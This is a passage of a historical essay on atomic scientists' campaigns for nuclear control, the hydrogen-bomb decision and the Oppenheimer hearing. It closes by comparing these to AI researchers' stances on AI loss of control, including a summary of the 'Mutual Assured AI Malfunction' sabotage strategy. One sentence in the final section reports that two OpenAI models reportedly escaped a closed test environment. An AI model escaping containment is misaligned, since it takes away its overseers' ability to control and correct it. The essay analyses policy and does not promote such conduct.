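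The Department of Energy considers this his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe say he also shifted mining and refining toward private industry, which may have mattered more. If private companies could lawfully mine uranium, a mine would no longer be a warning sign in itself, and inspectors would again have to find out where the ore went.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace all thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, so he could hardly back down.

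Wallace also objected to the order of concessions. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, because the Americans did not know how far its research had gone or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. The criticism was fair, but Baruch had worsened an imbalance that already existed in the scientists' own plan. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had said that the Authority must begin by getting control of raw materials, and they had set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

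Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Measures to verify the ban would come later. Walter Bedell Smith called this "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) and said it obscured the basic issue, which was inspection.

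Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his view that only cooperation among nations could. Oppenheimer's group had also found inspection inadequate, but had concluded that an international body must own the plants. Gromyko offered no alternative except the Security Council, where his government had a veto.

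That autumn the Soviet position seemed to soften. On October 12 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any verification. On November 9 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. The telegrams in Stalin's personal papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show close attention to how the Soviet case looked, but give no sign that he wanted an agreement. In October the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev had privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside."

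The commission approved Baruch's principles on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The talks continued into 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. A Ukrainian delegate told the Security Council that suspension would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national armaments.

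### Fear and public opinion

While the diplomats argued, the campaigners tried to build public support for control. Their greatest educational effort, according to Drueding, was the book *One World or None*, published in March 1946. Its contributors included Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York, and Louis Ridenour wrote a chapter called "There Is No Defense."

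The campaigners frightened people on purpose. In January 1946 *Collier's* published the chemist Harold Urey's article "I'm a Frightened Man," in which he told readers that he was writing to frighten them too. Baruch also appealed to fear, telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that failure would make every man "the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams 2005). The Spectator (1946) welcomed the speech but asked for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts.

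Opinion polls suggest that large majorities of Americans could favor an international agreement on the bomb without favoring the one the scientists had in mind. In September 1945 about 70 percent did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October only 17 percent favored control through the UN Security Council, but 67 percent wanted "England, Russia, France, [the] United States, China, and other countries" to "agree that atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon." Such a promise was much closer to Gromyko's later proposal than to Oppenheimer's, since it involved no inspectors or international ownership.

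By 1947 a majority thought atomic bombs made war less likely, and a majority was also willing to start an atomic war. That October, about 60 percent "thought that Russia was manufacturing atomic bombs in quantity," nearly two years before the first Soviet test. Zaidi and Dafoe, who collected these figures, note that Groves was about as wrong in the opposite direction.

The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' appeal to fear worked against them. They hoped frightened people would demand international control. But frightened people could also support other remedies, and once the talks stalled and the Soviet Union looked hostile, building a bigger arsenal seemed simpler. The campaigners had helped prepare the public for the arms race they were trying to prevent. Rabinowitch came close to admitting this in 1951, when he wrote that scientists had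 tried to frighten people into being rational and had frightened many of them into hatred.

Groves had already shown that the danger of atomic weapons could also be used to argue for American supremacy. In January 1946 he told Congress that the only choices were an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. If the world was going to have such weapons, he wrote, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most." A reader of *One World or None* who gave up on an agreement could accept supremacy without changing their mind about the danger.

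The best reply to Boyer is that most Americans already wanted to keep the bomb to themselves in the September 1945 poll, which was taken before the scientists began their campaign to frighten the public. Americans also had other reasons to be afraid, first Hiroshima itself and later the Canadian spy ring and Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe and Iran. Some military planners also expected fear to help the country's adversaries. A report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that impressing the horrors of atomic war on Americans could endanger the country while people in police states remained unaware of them.

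Fear also helped persuade officials to take the control plan seriously, radical as it was. Zaidi and Dafoe list the growing sense of danger as one reason, along with the recent war, the founding of the United Nations and the scientists' prestige. Boyer is right that fear could serve either policy, but the fear the scientists spread probably did little to cause the arms race. Polls showed that the public thought the bomb made war less likely, so people had not absorbed the scientists' message very deeply.

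### Why the talks failed

Stalin's aims are the strongest single explanation for the failure. He started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Some doubt remains, because Stalin might have judged a different American offer differently.

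Zaidi and Dafoe say better policymaking would not have been enough to secure international control. They argue that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union, the weaker and more secretive country, to a danger it would never accept. In their view, control would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or a Soviet Union content with junior status. They acknowledge that historians know less about the Soviet side than the American. However, evidence that has since emerged from Stalin's papers supports their argument.

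The American terms made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a recent study which concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. American officials never considered concessions on the plan as a whole, because they were demobilizing their army and wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. As a result, nobody tested how Stalin would have responded to a fairer offer.

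Secrecy made Washington less willing to make an agreement on international control. Truman expected the American monopoly to last a long time, mainly because Groves told him it would. Groves was still counting on his secret purchases of uranium ore, which he claimed in December 1945 covered 97 percent of the world's output. Bush and Conant doubted his forecast, but wartime secrecy rules had kept them from challenging it effectively. If Truman had expected a Soviet bomb by 1949, he would have had a stronger reason to bargain, though he might equally have decided to build bombs faster.

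Using the bomb without warning probably mattered less than the Franck Report had predicted. Hiroshima sped up the Soviet program, but a demonstration in the desert would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked, and his spies had been reporting on the project for years. Bohr's plan to consult him beforehand addressed the distrust more directly, but Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected it.

The scientists' one clear tactical mistake was to pay too little attention to American plans for international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 they put far more energy into civilian control at home than into studying those plans. When Truman chose Baruch in March, they were busy fighting Vandenberg's amendment to the McMahon bill. The appointment caught them unprepared, and they never found an effective response.

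The scientists also had no way to put pressure on Moscow. Drueding describes international control as the goal they most wanted and least understood how to pursue. Letters from voters could influence a senator but not Stalin. Szilard published an open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin*, but nobody delivered it to the Soviet government. A private American who negotiated with a foreign government risked breaking the Logan Act, which forbids this when that government is in a dispute with the United States. The diplomat George Kennan noticed this gap in the campaigners' plans when he met some of them in the summer of 1946. He reported, unkindly, that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens."

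Of these causes, the American terms were the one the scientists had the best chance of changing, and they had that chance only between January and June 1946. The advisers wrote the plan but had no say in who would present it. The campaigners had access to newspapers and friendly senators but were using them to influence the domestic bill. Together, the two groups might have persuaded the government to drop the quarrel over the veto or to make an early concession, such as a pause in making bombs. Stalin would probably still have refused, but he would have found it harder to defend refusing better terms, and Americans would have learned more about what he wanted.

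### Three schools among the scientists

After this failure, the scientists had to decide what to do without an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarizes a 1962 book in which the political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted their answers into three schools. The control school, which included Morrison and the chemist Linus Pauling, kept seeking international agreements. The finite containment school accepted that the United States needed atomic bombs to contain the Soviet Union but was reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. The infinite containment school, led by Teller and Lawrence, held that control was possible only in a completely open world and that an arms race was unavoidable until the political conflict behind it ended.

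These schools do not match the earlier division between advisers and campaigners. Oppenheimer and Lawrence had both been advisers, yet Gilpin puts them in different schools. The schools also overlapped, since many who favored finite containment, including Oppenheimer, still hoped for control. In September 1947 he told the National War College that the control proposals had been sound but that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union was destroying the basis for them. By then he had asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to have the United States withdraw from the talks.

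## What happened to advisers and campaigners in the early Cold War

After the failure of international control, the advisers still had an official place in government. Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee from its first meeting in January 1947. Its members included Conant, Fermi, the physicists I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the metallurgist Cyril Smith and the engineer Hartley Rowe. Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories joined in 1948. By law, their role was to advise on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). The campaigners had no official position, and by 1946 they already had to defend their loyalty.

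The committee had a good deal of influence at first, including over the hydrogen bomb, or Super. This weapon would use an atomic explosion to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. In March 1947, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Oppenheimer proposed giving it a low priority, and the other members apparently agreed. Fermi thought the work needed a theorist with Teller's ability but more pessimism. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on the Super from 1947 to 1949. But the armed forces had not asked for the weapon, so the committee had not yet had to overcome serious opposition.

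### The push for the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed in a memorandum that the effort on the Super should, if necessary, be as large as the wartime bomb project. He took the memorandum to McMahon and sent it to a National Security Council official, who passed it to Truman.

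Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, a physicist in Lawrence's laboratory, had lunch with McMahon on October 10. They told him that the Soviet Union might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. They had only thin evidence, which was that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on the light elements and that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to try for a bigger one. Kapitza had left the Soviet bomb project years before, but they were right that Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb.

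When the two men visited David Lilienthal, the AEC chairman, he turned his chair around and looked out the window. They did better with Rabi, who, by Alvarez's account, was glad to see "the first team back in." Meanwhile, Teller told his colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless." McMahon repeated the warning to the AEC on October 17.

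### The committee's advice

Eight members of the committee met in Washington from October 28 to 30. Seaborg was in Europe, but he had written that he could not conclude that the country should not build the hydrogen bomb. Conant, the firmest opponent, had told Oppenheimer that it would be built "over my dead body." Oppenheimer was less sure. He wrote to Conant on October 21 that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon," though he feared the country would come to rely on it for its safety. On October 30 he signed a recommendation never to produce it.

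In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, partly for technical reasons. Deuterium alone was too hard to ignite, so the bomb would probably need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that reactors make with neutrons. Each neutron used to make a tritium atom could instead have made a plutonium atom, which is about eighty times heavier. Making a kilogram of tritium therefore meant giving up about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a dozen or so bombs like the one used on Nagasaki. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it. Still, the committee gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years.

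The members also doubted that the Super was good value. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds. A thousand atomic bombs, spread out, would destroy ten times as much land as one Super with the same total energy. But deuterium was so cheap that the committee could not say which weapon would cost less per square mile destroyed.

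Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the hydrogen bomb. They argued that using a weapon of this size would mean slaughtering civilians and that it might become "a weapon of genocide." They also argued that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. If the Soviet Union built and used one, they said, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. They thought that by refusing to build it, the United States could set an example of limits on war.

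Fermi and Rabi condemned the Super as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they wanted American renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would probably detect the test that any serious program needed, even without inspectors.

Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group explained its position fully. It is unclear why Fermi and Rabi thought a Soviet Super should change the American decision if atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. No member explained why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. The majority's hope of setting an example was also less realistic than it looked from Washington, because Soviet work had begun before the Americans had anything to renounce. The conditional pledge would have been a better way to gauge Soviet intentions,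 with little risk if a weapon test was as easy to detect as Fermi and Rabi believed.

The same men recommended producing more bomb material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield. Conant wanted the country to rely on these weapons and on larger ground forces, so he was proposing a different military policy, not disarmament. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement. Lilienthal privately doubted that Truman would allow it.

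### Truman's decision

On November 9 the AEC's commissioners sided with the committee by three votes to two. Strauss put his case to Commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, in three written questions: could the Russians build a Super, might they try, and if so, could America risk not having one? Smyth answered yes to the first two and "I don't know" to the third.

Strauss, Teller, Lawrence and McMahon kept pressing for the project, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff came to support it too. Rabi later accused the scientists among them of breaking the rules by lobbying, but Oppenheimer was also lobbying, through an official committee. Secrecy kept the public almost entirely out of the argument. Even the best-informed critics of secrecy, at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had decided not to publish speculation about hydrogen bombs, in case it encouraged the Soviet Union to build one.

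Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now Secretary of State, to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. They met with him for a few minutes on January 31, 1950. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could make the bomb, and when they said yes, he said there was no choice. That day he announced that the AEC would continue work on it. Oppenheimer later testified that Acheson had sent word to him and Conant not to resign or speak out. Both stayed on the committee.

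By 1952 the nine members of the General Advisory Committee included the chemist Willard Libby and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had both wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The committee had been right about the 1949 design, which calculations soon showed to be unworkable. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one. Oppenheimer stopped arguing because he found it "technically so sweet." The United States tested the new design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon three years later.

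### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained an AEC consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer while the AEC investigated. Strauss by then chaired the AEC, and its general manager was Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945.

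Nichols sent Oppenheimer a letter with 24 charges on December 23. All but one dealt with his ties to Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly before 1946, and his conduct toward security officers. The most damaging charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him in the winter of 1942–43 about a man who could pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months to report it and then told Army officers a false story to protect Chevalier. When the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked why he had lied, Oppenheimer said it was "because I was an idiot."

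The last charge against Oppenheimer was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and discouraged other scientists from working on it. Nichols also repeated an allegation that Oppenheimer had circulated the General Advisory Committee's reports at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against the project. The case against him therefore included confidential advice that the government had requested. Vannevar Bush told the hearing that no board should use the opinions a man had expressed to judge whether he could serve his country.

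A three-man board heard the case from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Robb could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not cleared to see, and the FBI was reporting to Strauss on Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. Groves, who had ordered Oppenheimer's wartime clearance, testified that he would not clear him now, as he read the 1946 Act. Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but would prefer to see the country's interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more."

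The board found unanimously that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to cast doubt on his future service. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, said the decision would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country." On June 29, the day before the clearance would have expired, the commissioners upheld the result by four to one. They based their decision on his character and associations and said they had not relied on his opinions about the bomb. Smyth, who had also opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, cast the only vote for Oppenheimer.

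There was a real case against Oppenheimer. He had lied to security officers about an approach from a spy, and Eisenhower had tightened the security standard in 1953. But Groves had known about Chevalier since 1943, and the AEC had reviewed the file and cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The biggest change by 1954 was that his opponents in the hydrogen bomb dispute ran the AEC. Rabi told the board that the hearing was unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him."

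Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but never advised the government on secret matters again. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not retry the charges against him.

### Melcher and Condon

The campaigners' troubles started in June 1946. As the House prepared to debate the McMahon bill, the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC) began investigating the scientists' association at Oak Ridge. J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican on the committee, cited the scientists' support for international control as a sign of subversion. On July 18 William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, warned his colleagues that the FBI was watching them and that such attacks could destroy the organization.

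Some of the Federation's leaders already suspected that Daniel Melcher, the director of the National Committee on Atomic Information, followed the Communist line. On July 26 two of them told Attorney General Tom Clark that they feared a Communist takeover. An informer's account omits their names, but the historian Jessica Wang, whom Drueding follows here, thinks they were Higinbotham and his colleague Joseph Rush. Clark offered to check any suspects they named. Two days later the National Committee's executives dismissed Melcher, saying they needed someone better qualified and better known. Thirteen of the committee's fourteen staff resigned. Nobody in government had ordered the dismissal, so it shows how much damage the prospect of an investigation could do.

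The next target was Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee and now directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. On March 1, 1948, Thomas, by then HUAC's chairman, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." According to *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001), the charges rested on Condon's politics and acquaintances. HUAC quoted an FBI letter stating that he had met an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that their contacts were related to espionage. The affair also helped HUAC win a budget of $200,000, double the previous year's.

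Condon had strong defenders. The Commerce Department had already cleared him, Truman refused to give Congress his loyalty file, and the AEC cleared him in July. In September Truman greeted him on stage at a scientific meeting and attacked smears against scientists. Thomas later went to prison for payroll fraud.

But the accusations continued. Condon left government in 1951 for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works, and HUAC finally questioned him in 1952 and found no wrongdoing. In 1954 the Navy cleared him for a secret project, then revoked the clearance after a newspaper reported it. Vice President Nixon took credit for the revocation while campaigning. Condon gave up industrial work, and New York University withdrew an offer to head its physics department amid rumors that hiring him would cost it federal money. He didn't find a secure job until 1956, at Washington University in St. Louis,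 where Arthur Compton had made a practice of hiring scholars in his position.

### The dispute over AEC fellowships

In 1949 the advisers and campaigners were on the same side of a dispute over AEC fellowships. The AEC paid for the fellowships, which were in unclassified science, and the National Research Council chose the fellows on merit. That spring members of Congress discovered that Communists were eligible and demanded loyalty checks.

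In *A Letter to Senator McMahon*, which McMahon's committee put on record on May 17, Oppenheimer (1949) argued that the fellows would see no secrets and that the country would lose discoveries if it supported only people with conventional views. His example was artificial radioactivity, the basis of almost every peaceful use of atomic energy up to then. Frédéric Joliot, a Communist, had discovered it with his wife, Irène. Oppenheimer added that secret investigations bred "a morbid preoccupation with conformity" and could predict little, since a student's politics at twenty were a poor guide to his loyalty at thirty.

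Leaders of the scientific societies tried to prevent FBI investigations by accepting a milder measure, a sworn statement from each fellow that he was not a Communist. In the *Bulletin*, Szilard told them this would fail. He argued that if it was reasonable to demand the statement, it was also reasonable to check whether it was true. He recalled that German learned societies had accepted the dismissal of Jewish instructors in 1933 to protect colleagues with tenure. He wrote that most of the professors who were later forced out received their pensions until the day they entered concentration camps.

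Szilard was soon proved right about the investigations. On August 2 the Senate passed by voice vote a rider requiring the FBI to investigate every fellow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949). McMahon did not oppose it. The General Advisory Committee had drafted a unanimous protest on June 6, saying its members were "horrified" at extending "this whole semi-police apparatus" to the young. The AEC released the statement on August 5, after the vote, and Congress kept the rider.

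The Federation proposed that the AEC offer fellowships only for secret work and that a new civilian foundation fund all other fellowships. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. Its fellows had to swear a loyalty oath but did not face a routine FBI investigation, so the campaigners got part of what they wanted.

### The Federation's decline

During the fellowship dispute, the Federation could still organize a public campaign. In late May 1949, at least seven chapters held meetings to start letter-writing drives, and a press conference in New York made the front pages, according to the Federation's newsletter. But its Washington office had only one paid employee and relied on fifteen volunteers for much of the work. Far more scientists supported the Federation's positions than paid dues, and its officers expected to run short of money by October, even though its fixed costs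 were only about $250 a month.

The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists stopped raising money in 1948, when its members could no longer agree on which policy to campaign for. Some wanted a world government, others wanted more patience with the United Nations, and Harold Urey was considering an alliance against dictatorships. The National Committee lost most of its income, and the Federation's educational offshoot closed. The Federation had about thirty chapters in the 1950s but only two by 1970, according to Adam Briggle's encyclopedia article. Its budget for 1969 was about $7,000, less than a third of what it had spent in eight months of 1946.

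Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* describes how scientists first resisted the security system and later accommodated themselves to it. The Federation of American Scientists moved from rousing the public to quietly lobbying officials, especially over unfair clearance procedures. In May 1947 Oppenheimer had urged Higinbotham to make much the same change, from "prophets of doom" to specialists whom officials could use. Many of the Federation's proposals on clearances were eventually adopted, according to its own *The Early FAS and the FBI*. But by arguing over how officials should conduct loyalty investigations, the Federation accepted their authority to conduct them.

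The Federation's quieter approach did not free it from suspicion either. The Navy sent a reluctant scientist to report on the Federation's San Francisco chapter. Willard Libby, by then an AEC commissioner, asked whether the Attorney General had ever considered listing the Federation as subversive, because its newsletter seemed to oppose the government. The FBI replied that it had found no evidence of Communist control.

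Fear was only one cause of the decline. The Federation also lost its main goal when the United Nations talks failed, and many scientists who wanted to influence policy could now take advisory posts.

### Access, protection and reprisal

Access to officials protected a scientist as long as those who supported him held office, and an election could replace them. Condon survived the 1948 attacks from Congress largely because the President and the Commerce Department, who had the power to dismiss him, stood by him. Oppenheimer's chief opponent, by contrast, headed the agency that controlled his clearance.

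The other scientists who signed the 1949 reports kept their standing. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman, and Eisenhower sent Conant to Germany as High Commissioner. Galison and Bernstein note that Conant may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences over the bomb, but nobody put him on trial. Opposing the Super was therefore not enough to ruin an adviser. Oppenheimer also had a left-wing past, had lied on record, and had a personal enemy in Strauss.

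Public dissent did bring reprisals, often against people less able to fight them than Condon. The computer pioneer John Mauchly lost his clearance in January 1950 partly because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which was by then law. But dissent did not always end a career. Soon after Truman's announcement, Hans Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. AEC officials censored an article Bethe wrote for *Scientific American* and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. He still went on to work on the bomb and advise Eisenhower. Oppenheimer was punished far more severely for opposing the bomb, though he had kept his opposition inside the government.

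Most of these cases fit the claim that advisers have influence only when they recommend what officials already want. The committee controlled the hydrogen bomb program until powerful people wanted the bomb, and its protest over the fellowships achieved nothing. Paul Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, similarly finds that the government consistently defeated scientists who challenged its nuclear policy throughout the Cold War.

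The best evidence against the claim is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1957 Strauss, Teller and Lawrence were still telling Eisenhower that the country needed to go on testing. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that autumn, Eisenhower brought a broader group of scientists into the White House, including Bethe and Rabi. In April 1958 they advised him that a test ban would favor the United States. Their advice helped to change the policy, and he proposed technical talks with Moscow.

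Campaigners also helped by publicizing the danger of radioactive fallout. In 1958 Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 11,000 scientists. The State Department had earlier denied Pauling a passport, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of those who had collected the signatures. He refused, and later won the Nobel Peace Prize.

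Science did not settle the test ban negotiations. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that American and Soviet scientists at the technical talks disagreed along national lines about what instruments could detect and how to interpret the data. The two governments never agreed on inspections for underground tests, so they left underground tests out of the ban and prohibited the kinds that each could detect from outside the other's territory. In October 1949, Fermi and Rabi had suggested relying on that kind of detection. The arms race continued with underground tests, but the fallout from American and Soviet tests stopped.

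## AI researchers' approaches to security officials

AI researchers who fear a loss of control are divided much as the atomic scientists were. Some want security officials as allies, while others appeal to the public or leave AI companies. Private companies run the leading AI laboratories, whereas the Army ran the atomic laboratories in 1945. A researcher may therefore disagree with an employer that is itself in dispute with the Pentagon, and the two disagreements may be largely unrelated.

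### The case for security officials as allies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, published an early version of this case in June 2024. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He thought leaving this to a start-up made no more sense than developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise." He also thought the United States would have time to make its systems safe only if it had a comfortable lead over China, so he wanted the laboratories to guard their secrets much more strictly.

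Officials already want to do most of what they are being asked to do, which is to win a race and keep secrets. The protection against loss of control comes later, when they are supposed to give up part of their lead, and they might never think the lead is large enough to give any of it up.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) started from the same national interests and argued for restraint. It addressed officials who care about national survival and may care little about AI safety. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

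They argued that such officials have to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it fails or succeeds. A rival that loses control of its AI puts every country in danger, while one that keeps control may gain a "strategic monopoly," a position so strong that even nuclear weapons would not deter it. Someone who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy still has the second reason to worry. The Franck Report had addressed skeptics of international control in the same way.

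Hendrycks and his co-authors most fear an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed would do as much work as a million people. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of development into a year. They think that if anyone started such a process at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default."

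Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of sabotage could lead governments to restrain their AI projects. Rivals could spy on a project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A government could bury the data centers, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still do damage. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a government should expect its rivals to disable any project that those rivals consider an unacceptable risk. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to rush toward superintelligence. It also has a reason to accept inspections, because it wants rivals to leave its ordinary data centers alone.

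The argument does not require governments to trust each other, which is its main advantage over a voluntary pause. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a pause because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could yet verify it. They also ask the Pentagon to give up very little, since they consider AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength and want restraint mainly on bids for superintelligence.

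But restraint follows only if data centers remain easy to sabotage. An official who accepted the rest of the argument could still decide to build faster and protect the project better, much as Groves concluded in 1946 that the country needed supremacy without an enforceable agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably slow AI without stopping it for good. If projects became secure against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and a crisis could then escalate into war.

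### Official calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of competition with China. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

Hendrycks and colleagues pictured this program as a compound in the desert that satellites could watch and an enemy could attack. The commission had instead proposed giving leading AI, cloud and data-center companies multiyear contracts and first claim on the supplies they needed. But the main objection applies to both arrangements, because an openly declared race for AGI would alarm China wherever the data centers were. Hendrycks and colleagues also pointed out that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies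 are Chinese nationals. Many others would struggle to get a security clearance, so wartime secrecy would drive away people the project needed.

In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." His department inherited the AEC's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. That November President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, and his executive order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, which is different from the commission's race to AGI.

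### Public warnings and resignations

Staff at AI companies protested against military work well before the present disputes. In 2018 about four thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the U.S. government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a closed test environment. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, whereas the best-connected atomic scientists had stayed out of the Federation in 1945. Support from such senior people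 gives the letter more weight. They would probably say that they need the government's help, despite their influence over their own companies, because no company wants to slow down alone.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, gave much the same answer when he resigned from Anthropic that September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." But he told WIRED that Anthropic was much more responsible than OpenAI and that he didn't think it was cutting corners on safety. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon feared competition would push even a careful company to take larger risks. He proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI first agree on limits on self-improving AI, and he suggested that international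 agreements might follow.

Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes the difference in response mostly to timing, because by September most Americans opposed rapid data center construction and many worried about their electricity bills. If so, Coxon's audience may resemble the public of 1945, which was alarmed about the bomb but did not necessarily want the scientists' remedy.

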